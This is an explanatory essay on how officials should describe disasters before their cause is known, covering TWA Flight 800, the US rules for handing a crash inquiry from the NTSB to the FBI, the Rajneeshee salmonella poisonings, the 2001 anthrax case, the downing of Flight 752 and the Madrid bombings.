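# Calling a disaster an attack or an accident before the cause is known

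## What has to be decided before the cause is known

When an aircraft crashes, a power grid fails or a computer network goes down, officials have to speak before they know why. Within hours people ask whether it was an attack, meaning someone caused it on purpose to do harm, or an accident, meaning an unintended event such as a technical failure or a human mistake. Investigators often need months or years to find out. In the meantime airlines, police forces, governments and bereaved families act on what officials have told them, and there is no settled view of what officials should say.

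Trans World Airlines (TWA) Flight 800 left Kennedy Airport in New York for Paris at about 8:19 p.m. on 17 July 1996. At about 8:31 the Boeing 747 exploded and fell into the Atlantic near East Moriches, Long Island, killing all 230 people on board. Those times come from *In-flight Breakup Over the Atlantic Ocean*, a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent US agency that investigates transport accidents. Less was known on the first day. A TWA spokesman quoted by the Los Angeles Times (1996) knew of no threat against the aircraft and understood that the crew had reported nothing unusual by radio. Even the time of the explosion was uncertain, as he said the plane had disappeared from radar at 8:48, seventeen minutes after the time the NTSB settled on.

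CNN (2013) reports that in the first few hours, the Coast Guard and other crews pulled 100 bodies from the water, and an alert went out to the FBI. Jim Kallstrom, who ran the bureau's New York office, recalled that he would have bet his government pay on terrorism. He thought most of the country, including the White House, had the same hunch.

### Acting, leading and telling

A hunch like Kallstrom's is relevant to how responders act, which agency leads the inquiry, and what officials tell the public. These decisions require different amounts of evidence, though people tend to treat them as one.

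Responders have the least to decide about the cause. A rescue crew searches for survivors in the same way whatever brought the aircraft down. John Goglia, an NTSB member at the time of the crash, wrote in AIN's *TWA 800... 10 years later* (2006) that during the search the NTSB and the Federal Aviation Administration, the US air-safety regulator, were already securing radio recordings and radar data, which they would need whatever the cause. When the Navy later raised the wreckage, the teams tagged each piece with where it was found and kept it under tight control, because a court would want an unbroken chain of custody if the case turned out to be a crime. Teams can take these precautions without assuming a cause, and they have to take them early because it would be too late once a bombing was confirmed, even though some of the effort is wasted if the crash was an accident.

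Airport security also has to be decided before the cause is known, and a government can tighten it without saying that there was a bomb. President Bill Clinton took a week to do this after Flight 800 crashed. When a reporter asked the next morning whether he was ordering any new steps on airline safety, he said he wanted to wait until the investigation was further along (*Remarks on the Aircraft Tragedy in East Moriches, New York*, 1996). On 25 July he announced new security measures, gave the vice president 45 days to produce a plan for machines that detect explosives, and warned travellers to expect extra expense and inconvenience, while stressing that nobody yet knew why the plane had crashed (White House, 1996).

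The investigative lead is the agency that directs the inquiry and has first claim on the evidence. Goglia wrote that the lead would depend on whether Long Island was a crime scene or an accident site. Nobody knew which it was, and the FBI took control because it had more people on Long Island than the NTSB employed in the whole country. The Los Angeles Times' *FBI Ends Probe of TWA Flight 800 Crash* reports more than 500 FBI agents, while the NTSB had 368 staff in the 1997 fiscal year, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *National Transportation Safety Board Amendments Act of 1999* (1999). The inquiry officially remained an accident investigation, but the FBI set up a joint terrorism task force within hours and worked it as a criminal case, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *TWA Flight 800 Disaster*. The two agencies ran parallel inquiries.

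Clinton spoke publicly at 11:17 a.m. on 18 July, less than fifteen hours after the explosion. He said twice in a row that nobody knew the cause, but he also used the word "accident" twice. He reminded listeners that many people had immediately blamed foreigners for the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, and that the suspects turned out to be Americans. Asked about callers claiming responsibility, he declined to characterise them because some such calls are accurate and others come from people attaching themselves to a tragedy.

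By the middle of the first day, the FBI was pursuing terrorists, the NTSB was collecting evidence for a safety inquiry, and the president was telling the country that he did not know the cause. Acting on a suspicion without announcing it is not contradictory, though it can look like confusion or concealment, and some of the response was confused.

### Two false reports, and "undetermined"

An attribution is a statement of who or what caused an event. Kallstrom's bet was a working hypothesis as long as he kept it to himself. Officials make a false attack report if they tell the public that an event was an attack when it was not, and a false accident report if they say that an attack was an accident or a natural event.

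With Flight 800, the danger was that an accident would be called an attack. The NTSB eventually determined that the mixture of fuel and air in the centre wing tank had exploded. It could not establish the ignition source with certainty, but the most likely one was a short circuit outside the tank that sent excessive voltage into it through the fuel gauge wiring. After Oklahoma City, early statements correctly called the bombing an attack but blamed the wrong people.

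The other course is to tell the public that the cause is undetermined. This is true for as long as nobody knows the cause, but it is harder to say than it seems. The American Presidency Project's *Press Briefing by Mike McCurry* (1996) records the White House press secretary taking questions on 18 July. A reporter asked whether the president still held that there was no evidence of terrorism. McCurry said yes, because nothing so far favoured one explanation over another. Someone then asked whether there was also nothing to suggest an accident. The transcript shows no reply, and the next topic is the Olympics.

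On its own, "no evidence of terrorism" sounds like "accident", so an official who means "undetermined" has to make clear that they are calling the disaster neither an attack nor an accident. The phrase also sounds like ruling out, which is a public statement that investigators have excluded a particular cause. On 31 October 1999, the day EgyptAir Flight 990 crashed into the Atlantic, a reporter asked President Clinton about foul play. He replied, in his *Remarks on the EgyptAir Flight 990 Aircraft Tragedy*, that there was no evidence of it "at this time" and that it was better for people not to draw conclusions. He included "at this time" to make clear that he had excluded nothing, but headlines tend to leave those words out.

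An attribution is premature if officials state it with more confidence than the evidence at that moment supports, whether or not it later proves true. If an official had announced on television at nine o'clock on the night of the crash that a mechanical fault had destroyed the plane, he would have been right, but he would have been guessing, because nobody had yet examined the wreckage, listened to the cockpit recorder or checked the bodies for blast injuries. Some of what investigators found later seemed at first to contradict him. Goglia recalled that a section of fuselage just ahead of the wing was among the first parts to come off, and that many people thought only an explosive device could account for it. An official who announces a mechanical fault with the same confidence after every crash will eventually do so after a bombing.

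Most crashes are accidents, which is also evidence, and it would have supported a cautious "more likely an accident than not". Even that conclusion was weaker than usual in July 1996, because a ValuJet airliner had crashed in Florida two months earlier and, Goglia wrote, the NTSB had not yet determined whether that crash was deliberate.

### How the lead passes from the NTSB to the FBI

In 1996, federal law gave an NTSB investigation of an air crash priority over any other federal agency's, with no exception for suspected crimes. Congress added such an exception in 2000. The American rule for handing the lead from a safety agency to the police, or back, is in section 1131(a)(2)(B) of Title 49 of the U.S. Code.

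The NTSB leads the investigation at the start. Other federal agencies may take part but have no say in its decision on probable cause. The implementing regulation, which FindLaw reproduces, gives the NTSB first access to wreckage and witnesses and sole authority over when and how anyone tests the evidence. Under the same regulation, the NTSB is not a first responder. It joins the emergency command at the site to protect the evidence and must not interfere with the response, so the law already separates the first of the three decisions from the second.

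If a federal law enforcement agency merely suspects an intentional criminal act, it can notify the NTSB, which must then work with that agency to preserve evidence of the act. The notification does not change which agency leads the investigation.

Only the Attorney General, who heads the Justice Department, to which the FBI belongs, can transfer the lead in an investigation from the NTSB to the FBI. The Attorney General must first consult the chairman of the NTSB, who has no veto. The test is whether the circumstances "reasonably indicate" that someone may have caused the accident by committing a crime on purpose. The Attorney General need only have reasonable grounds to think a crime possible, even if it is not likely. Because the suspected act must be intentional, a prosecutor who suspects criminal carelessness, say in maintenance, may investigate it but cannot get the lead for the FBI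 on that ground.

Once the Attorney General makes the determination and notifies the NTSB, the NTSB must give up its priority to the FBI. The NTSB may continue its own investigation, and the agencies must still exchange what they learn in a timely manner. The section contains no procedure for returning the lead to the NTSB if the crime theory proves wrong, and it does not require anyone to tell the public that the lead has changed or why.

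The Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation was worried about the safety inquiry, according to its report on the bill, *National Transportation Safety Board Amendments* (2000). Other agencies had opened separate investigations that impeded the NTSB's. Courts had issued orders that stopped it from testing critical components, and its investigators had been unable to interview transport operators. The committee cited the ValuJet crash, the crash of a Fine Air cargo jet and a grade-crossing collision in Indiana, and complained that the delays held up findings of cause and safety recommendations. The bill therefore restated the NTSB's priority over accident scenes and added the handoff as an exception.

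The Senate committee's examples don't include TWA 800, but the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure mentioned it in 1999, when reporting on an earlier version of the bill. It noted that the NTSB had cited the crash, whose nature was "initially unknown", as grounds for clarifying the NTSB's priority. The committee added that without a clear rule, compromises between agencies could depend on the personalities involved. It justified the exception by the need to preserve evidence for a prosecution from the start, and recorded that the NTSB and the FBI had negotiated the wording. In the final debate (Congressional Record, 2000), Bud Shuster, who managed the bill, said an FBI takeover was for "very limited cases". The law's wording is looser than that. Both committees summarised the clause as applying when it appears that a criminal act caused the accident, but the law requires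 only circumstances indicating that one may have.

The same act also widened the legal meaning of "accident" to include the destruction of a vehicle "regardless of whether the initiating event is accidental or otherwise", so that the NTSB would keep its priority whatever the cause. The destruction of an airliner by a bomb is therefore an accident under the statute, but if an official calls it one on television, most viewers will wrongly conclude that it wasn't deliberate.

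A handoff to the FBI settles who controls the wreckage, but observers will also take it as a judgment about the cause. The Attorney General cannot order one without finding reasonable indications of a possible crime, so anyone who knows the rule can work out what the government thinks. Anyone who doesn't will see the FBI take over from the accident investigators and conclude that the disaster was an attack, though officials have found only that it may have been. Leaving the NTSB in charge has the opposite effect, because each day without a handoff makes an accident seem more likely. McCurry seems to have sensed this in 1996. When a reporter asked about an offer of help from Israel's prime minister, he praised the two countries' work on counterterrorism and quickly added that it was much too early to suggest any conclusion.

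Police who only suspect a crime can ask the NTSB to preserve evidence without changing any agency's role. If the lead does move to another agency, officials can explain in the announcement that the Attorney General has found only that a crime is possible, that the NTSB is continuing its own work, and that the cause remains undetermined. Without that explanation, people may take the choice of agency as a judgment about the cause.

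There are four main views of what officials should tell the public before the cause is known. The first is to presume an attack until investigators rule it out, so that people protect themselves against another. The second is to presume an accident until there is evidence of a crime. The third is to release established facts but name no cause until the inquiry has determined one. The fourth is to give a provisional judgement of the cause, say how sure they are, and revise it as evidence comes in.

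## The case for presuming an attack until it is ruled out

Some people argue that investigators should presume an attack until they have ruled it out, because the evidence of one disappears quickly. Restaurants throw out spoiled food, salvage crews move wreckage, and a culprit who hears that the police aren't looking for him has time to leave or to destroy what he used. Police who treat an accident as a crime waste effort and frighten people, but they can admit the mistake and stand down. Supporters of this approach consider the opposite mistake much worse, because by the time the police learn the truth, the evidence may be gone and a second attack may already have happened.

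The FBI worked much like this on Flight 800. Epidemiologists have come closer to writing it down as a rule. Török, Tauxe and colleagues had missed an attack themselves, so in *A Large Community Outbreak of Salmonellosis Caused by Intentional Contamination* (1997) they advised health officials to consider sabotage whenever a large, unexplained outbreak seems to have spread in a way that fits no established pattern, and then to ask the police to consider their own investigation. This is milder than presuming an attack, because it applies only to strange outbreaks.

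### Salmonella in The Dalles

On 17 September 1984 the health department in The Dalles, an Oregon town of about 10,500 people, began to hear from residents who had fallen ill after eating at two restaurants. By 10 October, 751 people had caught *Salmonella* Typhimurium, a bacterium that causes fever and diarrhoea. At least 45 went to hospital, and nobody died. Eight of the ten affected restaurants had salad bars, compared with three of the other 28 in town. The department closed every salad bar on 25 September, and new cases fell abruptly.

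Nobody could work out how the bacteria had got into the food. The affected restaurants had no common supplier and used two separate water systems, and the suspect dish varied from potato salad to blue cheese dressing. Health officials came to suspect the restaurants' staff. In *The town that was poisoned*, a speech to the House of Representatives on 28 February 1985, Weaver (1985) reported that most investigators still believed food handlers were somehow responsible.

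James Weaver, an Oregon congressman, thought they were wrong. His best argument came from a restaurant where the same staff stocked separate salad bars, with the same food, for the main dining room and for private banquets. Many diners in the main room fell ill, but nobody who had eaten only at a banquet did. If a sick cook had been the source, people in both rooms should have fallen ill.

The investigators considered sabotage early on and rejected it. Török and colleagues list nine reasons, and several are assumptions about how a poisoner behaves. The investigators expected a poisoner to have a visible motive, to claim responsibility or make demands, and to strike once rather than risk returning. Other reasons came from past experience. The investigators knew of only two earlier cases in which someone had deliberately contaminated food with a biological agent. An accident would have required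 several things to go wrong at once, but each had happened in other outbreaks, and even thorough inquiries sometimes never find a source. The police had looked into a few odd incidents without finding a pattern, and no restaurant seemed to have an employee with a grudge. A few employees had also fallen ill before any customers, which did point towards the staff.

All of this made sabotage less likely but did not rule it out, so investigators who presumed an attack would have had to keep looking. The poisoners belonged to a commune of followers of the Indian guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh, who had bought a ranch in the county in 1981 and were in conflict with their neighbours over land use. They poured salmonella cultures onto salad bars and into coffee creamers to test a plan to make voters too ill to take part in the county election of 6 November. They did not claim responsibility because they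 wanted the operation to stay secret, and they may have gone back to some restaurants because their first attempts had made too few people ill.

The cause became known more than a year after the first reports, when the commune was falling apart. On 2 October 1985 investigators searched its medical centre and found an open vial of salmonella, which the laboratory had bought from a commercial supplier before the outbreak. Tests over the following months matched it to the outbreak strain. Two members pleaded guilty in April 1986 and were each sentenced to four and a half years.

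During that year the people responsible still had their laboratory. They had already contaminated produce in a grocery store and planned to contaminate the city's water. Török and colleagues report no second outbreak in the town, so the delay seems not to have made anyone else ill. But it left investigators with less evidence, because commune members' testimony was too incomplete or imprecise to match the poisonings to the dates customers fell ill.

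It's less certain that a presumption of attack would have saved the year. Török and colleagues claim only that more suspicion might have led them to the source sooner. By February 1985, Weaver had a strong circumstantial case, including the commune's well-equipped medical laboratory, and he called for an intensive police investigation. The vial turned up seven months later. According to a blog post from Oxford University Press, some residents also suspected the commune but got nowhere without hard evidence or direction from the health authorities. A presumption of attack could at least have supplied the direction. The Centers for Disease Control (CDC), the federal public health agency, has since turned the outbreak into a training exercise, *Case Study III*, which teaches health workers to recognise findings that suggest a covert act and report them to the police.

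### The first anthrax case of 2001

On 4 October 2001, three weeks after the September 11 attacks, US health secretary Tommy Thompson told reporters at the White House that a 63-year-old man in Florida had anthrax. People occasionally catch this bacterial disease from wool, hides and other animal products. According to the transcript, CNN's *Target Terrorism* (2001), Thompson repeatedly called it an isolated case and, when asked about terrorism, said there was no evidence of it. He didn't know whether the man had handled wool, but he volunteered that the man had drunk from a stream in North Carolina the week before. When a reporter asked whether anyone could catch anthrax by drinking, Thompson said, "We don't know yet."

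To show that natural cases occur, Thompson cited one in Texas within the past year and one in Florida in 1974. But he also said that the new patient appeared to have inhaled the bacteria, and PBS (2001) reported the same day that the Texas case was not pulmonary, so his most recent precedent was a different form of the disease. He also conceded that doctors could have missed other cases over the past year, which left him little support for calling the new case "isolated".

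His account lasted about a week. By 12 October he was appearing with the attorney general and postal officials at the Department of Justice's *AG News Briefing With HHS Secretary Tommy Thompson* (2001). Five days later, CNN's *Anthrax Scare* (2001) reported that more than 20 of Senate majority leader Tom Daschle's staff had tested positive for exposure after a contaminated letter reached his office, though the FBI cautioned that early tests could give false positives. On 29 October, a CDC official at the White House's *Press Briefing by Homeland Security Director Tom Ridge* (2001) reported 12 confirmed and six suspected cases.

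Presuming an attack would have changed little about the investigation, because the FBI was already working on the case on 4 October. CDC staff were retracing the patient's movements in two states and preparing to check hospitals for similar illnesses. The presumption would have changed what Thompson told the public. He asked people with severe respiratory illness to see a doctor, but also said people should not do "anything different than what they're doing". We can't tell whether a franker statement would have spared any later victims. Investigators were still asking what the man had eaten and where he had been, so they couldn't have warned anyone about envelopes.

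### Two governments that denied it

The Oregon investigators and Thompson were wrong about what they were looking at. Thompson had a reason to keep the country calm, but he also told reporters that the FBI was involved and that he didn't know the source. In the next two cases, the official account came from a government that would suffer if the truth came out. Under Annex 13, the international standards for investigating air accidents, the state where the aircraft came down normally runs the inquiry, even if that state is to blame.

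On 31 October 2015 a Metrojet Airbus flying from the Egyptian resort of Sharm el-Sheikh to St Petersburg broke up over the Sinai, killing all 224 people on board. Senior American and British officials soon suggested that a terrorist bomb was responsible. On 6 November President Vladimir Putin halted Russian flights to Egypt. According to *Russia suspends flights to Egypt following Sinai plane crash*, the Kremlin called this a precaution, and Russia and Egypt insisted it was too early to draw conclusions.

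The physical evidence at that stage suggested an attack. The 7 November notice in the Interstate Aviation Committee's *A321 EI-ETJ 31.10.2015* (2015) records that the flight data recorder stopped at 9,400 metres after a normal flight with no sign of a technical failure, and that the wreckage lay across more than 13 kilometres. The committee, which represented Russia in the Egyptian inquiry, drew no conclusion about the cause. Flight 800 had also broken up without warning, but it was not bombed.

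Russia concluded on 17 November that a bomb containing up to 2.2 pounds (1 kg) of TNT had been on board, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Egypt still won't say that ISIS bombed Russian plane*. The head of the FSB, Russia's security service, told Putin that it was a terrorist act, Time reported. The American and British governments said only that an attack was likely. On 14 December, Egypt's civil aviation ministry announced that its preliminary report had found no evidence "so far" of terrorism or any other criminal act, according to Reuters' *Egypt says no evidence of terrorism in Russian plane crash* (2015).

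Taken literally, Egypt's statement meant that the cause was undetermined. But NPR (2015) pointed out that Egypt had made similar statements ever since the crash and had never acknowledged that a bomb was possible, and added that a bomb on a plane full of tourists would hurt an already struggling tourism industry. Russian Aviation's headline, *Egypt's Report Finds No Terror Attack in A321 Crash* (2015), presented a failure to find evidence of an attack as a finding that there had been no attack.

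In August and September 2016 the Egyptian-led team laid out the wreckage in a Cairo hangar. On the anniversary of the crash the Interstate Aviation Committee announced that the work showed a high-energy force had acted on the aircraft's skin from the inside outwards, and that internal overpressure had caused a rapid decompression. The committee avoided the word "bomb" and said analysis was continuing, but the finding fits the Russian conclusion far better than it fits an ordinary mechanical failure.

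In the meantime, Egypt's account gave people no reason to worry about security at Sharm el-Sheikh, where the flight had begun, but many didn't believe it. Several airlines postponed flights to the airport until its security improved, according to Time, and by December tourism in the resort had fallen sharply. The airlines and travellers had been warned by other governments. In the first week the Interstate Aviation Committee twice reminded the public that under Annex 13 only Egypt could release information from the inquiry, and that the other participants needed its consent to do so.

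Iran's denials were more emphatic. Early on 8 January 2020 it fired ballistic missiles at two Iraqi bases housing American troops, and it put its air defences on high alert for a counterstrike. Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 took off from Tehran at 6:12 a.m. A unit of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces, fired a missile at it at 6:14 and another thirty seconds later. The aircraft hit the ground at 6:18, killing all 176 people on board. The Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021) gives these times. Canada lost 55 citizens and was hardly neutral, but Iran accepts in its own final report that its missiles brought the aircraft down.

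That morning a spokesman for Iran's roads ministry blamed an engine fire, and the disaster management agency's early assessment was a technical fault. Neither cited any evidence, and a pilot approaching Tehran had already told the control tower that he had seen missiles in the air. A military spokesman called reports of a missile "ridiculous". On 9 January the head of civil aviation, Ali Abedzadeh, claimed to be certain that no missile had hit the plane. By then Canada had confronted Iran with its intelligence, and The New York Times had published a video of a missile exploding in the sky. Abedzadeh repeated his denial on 10 January, hours before President Hassan Rouhani admitted that missiles fired through "human error" had destroyed the aircraft.

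The Canadian team found the initial response uncoordinated, so some of those who issued the denials may not have known the truth, but others in the government certainly did. Bulldozers were at the crash site within hours, and foreign journalists who arrived on the morning of 10 January found most of the wreckage gone and no sign of a cordon. The foreign investigators entitled to take part could no longer examine the wreckage where it had fallen. In *Remarks*, Garneau (2021), who presented the report as Canada's foreign minister, described this as part of a cover-up.

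The denials also misled people who were about to fly. Tehran's airport resumed departures at 7:49 a.m., about an hour and a half after the crash. Iran never issued a notice to airlines about the danger around Tehran, so passengers and crews boarded while the official explanation for the crash was an engine fire.

The word "attack" only partly fits the downing of Flight 752. The operator fired on purpose, but the Canadian team judged that he had probably mistaken the airliner for a hostile target, and it found no evidence of premeditation. Iran eventually blamed "human error", which is true of the operator, though the team also blamed senior officials for keeping the airspace open. Iran had earlier reported an accident, falsely blaming a technical fault and insisting that no missile had hit the plane.

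### How far honest error and denial support the view

The Dalles case is the best evidence for presuming an attack. The investigators wanted the right answer and had clues pointing to sabotage, but they gave up on that explanation because it seemed improbable. The habit of suspicion that this view recommends could have helped them. The anthrax case is weaker evidence because the FBI was suspicious enough to investigate from the start, and the error was in what Thompson told the public.

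The Egyptian and Iranian cases support a narrower rule than presuming an attack, which is that outsiders should discount an accident report from a government that the truth would embarrass. Neither government went wrong because it lacked suspicion. The Iranian unit knew it had fired, and a rule telling officials to presume an attack would not have stopped anyone willing to bulldoze a crash site. Russia's government and several airlines acted without waiting for Egypt, and Canada's intelligence forced Iran to admit the truth within days.

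A more direct remedy is to change who investigates. In March 2026 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that issues Annex 13, adopted an amendment that explicitly addresses conflicts of interest. Stovold, Wilson and Bond (2026) explain in *Silence as Risk* that the amendment treats handing an inquiry to another state or a regional body as a legitimate way to keep the inquiry credible, and calls for investigators to have unrestricted and timely access to evidence. Most of the changes take effect in November 2028. The amendment carries no sanctions, so a state determined to hide what it did could probably still keep control of the inquiry.

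### Whether the public has to be told

Failure to act caused most of the losses in these cases. Investigators in The Dalles needed a police inquiry into the commune, and they could have requested one without announcing it. An announcement might have prompted the poisoners to get rid of the vial. The wreckage of Flight 752 needed to be cordoned off. The evidence so far supports investigating as if there had been a crime, but not telling the public that there was one.

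Some of the most useful steps, like the airport security measures after Flight 800, could be taken without deciding on a cause. The health department closed the salad bars in The Dalles when it did not yet know how the bacteria had got there. Putin stopped the flights to Egypt while his government was saying it was too early to judge.

A public accusation also harms people if it's wrong, and sometimes when it's right. Weaver admitted to the House that he had no direct evidence of sabotage, but said he was very positive that it had taken place and spent much of his speech on the Rajneeshees. His accusation was premature, although it proved true. Two members of the commune were eventually charged over the poisoning, but about 2,000 people lived there, and Weaver himself mentioned reports that outsiders had threatened to go there with shotguns.

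One argument for presuming an attack publicly is that silence leaves the next target unwarned. The police can preserve evidence quietly, but a restaurant owner won't know to watch his salad bar for a poisoner, and a doctor is less likely to test for anthrax after the health secretary has called the only case isolated. The Oregon epidemiologists' conduct supports this argument. After the salad-bar poisonings were found to be deliberate, the CDC sent its findings to state health officials but did not submit them to a journal. Török and colleagues mention the fear of copycats like those who followed the 1982 cyanide poisonings of Tylenol capsules. They knew of no imitations, although regional news media had covered the case. By 1997 they had decided that wider knowledge would help others recognise the next attack and was worth the risk. Health workers elsewhere had by then gone more than a decade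 without a published account from the investigators.

This is a good argument against silence, and a better one against the sort of reassurance Thompson gave. It doesn't show that officials must announce a presumed attack, because people can take precautions against a danger without knowing its cause. On 4 October, Thompson could truthfully have said that inhaled anthrax was extremely rare, that nobody knew how the man had caught it, that the FBI was checking whether it was deliberate, and that doctors should look for more cases. More people will ignore a warning like this than one that uses the word "attack", but officials don't have to retract it if the cause turns out to be natural.

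A warning helps only if it also reaches the people in danger. At 3:40 a.m., two and a half hours before Flight 752 took off and was shot down, the US Federal Aviation Administration barred American carriers from Tehran's airspace because someone might mistake a civilian aircraft for a military one. The notice described the danger almost exactly without assigning blame. But it applied only to American carriers, and the flight's operator, Ukraine International Airlines, was not on the distribution list.

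## The case for presuming an accident until there is evidence of a crime

The opposite rule is to treat a disaster as an accident until someone finds evidence of a crime. Its supporters argue first that disasters are rarely attacks. Senator Charles Grassley made that argument at a May 1999 hearing on the Flight 800 investigation, the transcript of which was published as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Administrative Oversight of the Investigation of TWA Flight 800* (2000). He said that the vast majority of explosions like Flight 800's are accidents, and that the FBI had shown its inexperience by assuming sabotage first.

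How much this proves depends on the kind of disaster. The Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA's) *Reduction of Fuel Tank Flammability in Transport Category Airplanes* (2008) counts 18 aircraft damaged or destroyed by fuel tank explosions since 1960. Of the four recent cases it discusses most closely, only Flight 800 and an Avianca Boeing 727 exploded in flight. A terrorist's bomb set off the Avianca plane's tank near Bogotá in 1989. Most crashes are accidents, but an investigator in July 1996 who knew only that an airliner had exploded while climbing had less reason to expect an accident.

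Supporters also think a false accusation does more damage than a false reassurance. A government that names an enemy comes under pressure to retaliate, perhaps against a country that did nothing. Police and neighbours turn on people who resemble the supposed attackers. Money goes to guards and scanners while the fault that caused the disaster goes unrepaired. Supporters argue that if there was a bomb, a safety inquiry will usually find evidence of it, and officials can then treat the disaster as a crime.

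Even a correct report of an attack can harm an innocent person. Ten days after Flight 800 crashed, a bomb exploded at the Atlanta Olympics. Richard Jewell, the security guard who had spotted the bomb, was publicly known as an FBI suspect for nearly three months before prosecutors cleared him.

American law on air crashes leans towards presuming an accident by putting the NTSB in charge at the start. In 1996, however, the FBI took control of the Flight 800 inquiry anyway.

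### The FBI's inquiry into Flight 800

No official ever announced that someone had attacked Flight 800. The day after the crash, when a reporter mentioned talk of a surface-to-air missile, McCurry replied that no official "with half a brain" ought to be speculating about it. In the American Presidency Project transcript, he also denies that Clinton had favoured any theory in his calls to congressional leaders. AVweb's *TWA 800* (1997), a trade-press commentary, accused the administration of jumping on the terrorism bandwagon. That criticism is fair of how quickly the administration turned to airport security, but not of what it said about the cause.

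Flight 800 shows what can happen when an agency works as if there had been an attack while the government tells the public it doesn't know the cause. It was therefore not a case of a false report of an attack.

The FBI had reasons for suspicion. According to the NTSB's *Response to Petition for Reconsideration* (2014), 258 of the 736 witnesses whose statements the agency considered saw a streak of light, and 25 of those thought it had come from the surface or the horizon. Many took the streak for a missile. The FBI asked the CIA for help, and Tauss, an analyst who worked on the case, explains in *The Crash of TWA Flight 800* how his team tested the idea.

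The analysts knew where the aircraft was when its recorders stopped, so they could work out how long the sound of the explosion took to reach each witness. One witness, in a beachfront apartment, heard loud noises just after the burning wreckage hit the water. The sound would have taken about 49 seconds to reach him, so the aircraft must have exploded about 49 seconds before the impact. Another witness, in a small boat, heard the blast as he watched a wing break away, which the analysts placed about 42 seconds after the explosion by the same method. The wing's separation produced the two fireballs that many people remembered. Anyone who saw a streak rise a few seconds before those fireballs was therefore watching an aircraft that had already exploded and was trailing burning fuel.

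On 28 March 1997 the CIA told the FBI that there had been no missile attack. The FBI kept its inquiry open until 18 November, when Kallstrom announced that the bureau was suspending it after sixteen months. The NTSB adopted its finding of a fuel tank explosion on 23 August 2000.

Critics think the FBI should have ended its criminal inquiry much sooner. Michael Marx, who had been the NTSB's chief metallurgist, told the Senate hearing that a bomb or missile was a reasonable theory at first, when the aircraft had fallen out of the sky for no apparent reason and most of it lay under 100 feet of water. He thought it became unreasonable between late September and November 1996, once investigators had most of the wreckage in a hangar and found no sign of bomb or missile damage. His testimony supports a criminal inquiry of two to four months instead of sixteen, but not presuming an accident from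 the first day.

The most serious accusation concerned the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms (ATF), which investigates many more explosions than the FBI does. In January 1997 the ATF wrote a report blaming a mechanical failure. Prosecutors must give the defence any evidence that might clear a suspect, and Grassley accused the FBI of suppressing the report because it could have helped a bomber in court. If he was right, treating the crash as a crime had given the FBI a reason to withhold useful safety information. The FBI produced an unsigned draft letter from March 1997 that mentioned the report as an enclosure, but the NTSB had no record of receiving it.

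Grassley also praised the ATF for reaching the right answer ten months before the FBI, but this deserves less credit than he gave it, because the ATF may not yet have had the evidence to be sure. Lopez (1997) reported on the first anniversary of the crash that the NTSB still didn't know why the tank had exploded.

### Costs on record

The FBI hampered the safety investigators through its control of the wreckage. It banned cameras from the hangar, so Marx had to ask an FBI photographer for the pictures he needed. He testified that he never received one set, taken in October 1996. He eventually broke the rule, and a more senior FBI official then let him take his own pictures. He also knew from documents that someone had brought a psychic to the hangar.

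Goglia remembered the arrangement more kindly, writing in AIN that the parallel inquiries complicated the work but mostly satisfied both agencies. He put the cost of the investigation at more than $50 million, but suspicion of terrorism doesn't account for most of that. The NTSB would have needed to raise and reassemble the aircraft whatever the FBI believed, because the order in which the pieces came off led investigators to the tank.

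Many Americans also doubted that a mechanical failure brought down TWA Flight 800. Gallup's *Cause Of TWA Flight 800 Crash Not Settled In Americans' Minds* (1997) found that in May of that year 44% blamed a mechanical failure and 27% a US Navy missile fired by accident. Another 8% believed in a terrorist attack, 6% chose something else and 15% had no opinion. No agency had yet determined the cause, so the 56% who did not blame a mechanical failure were not rejecting an official finding. The most popular alternative was the accidental missile, not the terrorist attack that the FBI had been investigating.

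Doubts about the finding persisted. Henry Hughes, an NTSB investigator who had testified at Grassley's hearing, was the first-named signatory of a 2013 petition asking the board to reconsider, which it refused in 2014. Newsday's *Honor TWA Flight 800 victims with the truth* (2026) reports that some families are still suing over a supposed military missile. Documents from the criminal inquiry have helped prolong the dispute. According to i24NEWS's *FBI documents revealed*, newly released records include faxes sent from Cairo two days after the crash claiming responsibility. They also include an FBI memorandum from February 1997, the month before the CIA completed its analysis, that mentions abundant circumstantial evidence of a missile fired from the sea.

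Whether the FBI caused the disbelief is less clear. Goglia traces many of the conspiracy theories to early news stories that exaggerated small facts, and witnesses would have talked about a streak of light even if the FBI had stayed out of the investigation.

Two false alarms at water utilities did much less harm. In November 2011 a pump burned out at a small water district near Springfield, Illinois. Someone had logged in to the control system from a Russian IP address months earlier, and a state intelligence centre reported that a hacker had damaged the pump. A security consultant made the report public, and news outlets around the world described a foreign cyberattack on an American utility. Within two weeks the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security said they had found no evidence of an intrusion. Kim Zetter explained the login in Wired's *Comedy of Errors Led to False 'Water-Pump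 Hack' Report* (2011). Jim Mimlitz, a contractor, had checked the system at the utility's request while on a family holiday in Russia. Nobody had phoned him, although his user name was in the log beside the address.

On 8 February 2021 the sheriff of Pinellas County, Florida, announced that an intruder had got into the controls of the water plant in Oldsmar and raised the setting for sodium hydroxide, or lye, from 100 to 11,100 parts per million. An operator had put it back at once and nobody was hurt. Two years later the FBI said it had been unable to confirm that a targeted intrusion caused the change, and Oldsmar's city manager at the time of the incident said an employee had probably done it by mistake. The cause is still undetermined, so the report of an attack has not been proven false, but the sheriff's attribution was premature. His announcement did some good, because within days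 federal agencies warned utilities about shared passwords and outdated software, which were dangerous whoever had changed the setting.

Officials can be right that a disaster was an attack and still do this kind of harm by blaming the wrong group. On 11 March 2004, three days before a general election, ten bombs on four commuter trains in Madrid killed more than 190 people. The Spanish government blamed ETA, the Basque separatist group, and its interior minister said there was no doubt. At Spain's urging, the UN Security Council passed a resolution the same day that named ETA as the perpetrator. That afternoon, police searched a van near the station where the bombers had boarded and found detonators and a recording of verses from the Koran. Spanish courts later convicted members of an Islamist cell.

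Two days after the bombings, a baker in Pamplona named Ángel Berrueta refused to put up a poster against ETA. A policeman's wife quarrelled with him, and her husband and son then killed him. The governing party lost the election the next day, though political scientists disagree about how much of its defeat came from the false accusation against ETA and how much from the bombings themselves or the unpopular war in Iraq. The FBI later wrongly matched a fingerprint from a bag of detonators to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon and a convert to Islam, and held him for two weeks. The US government apologised and paid him $2 million.

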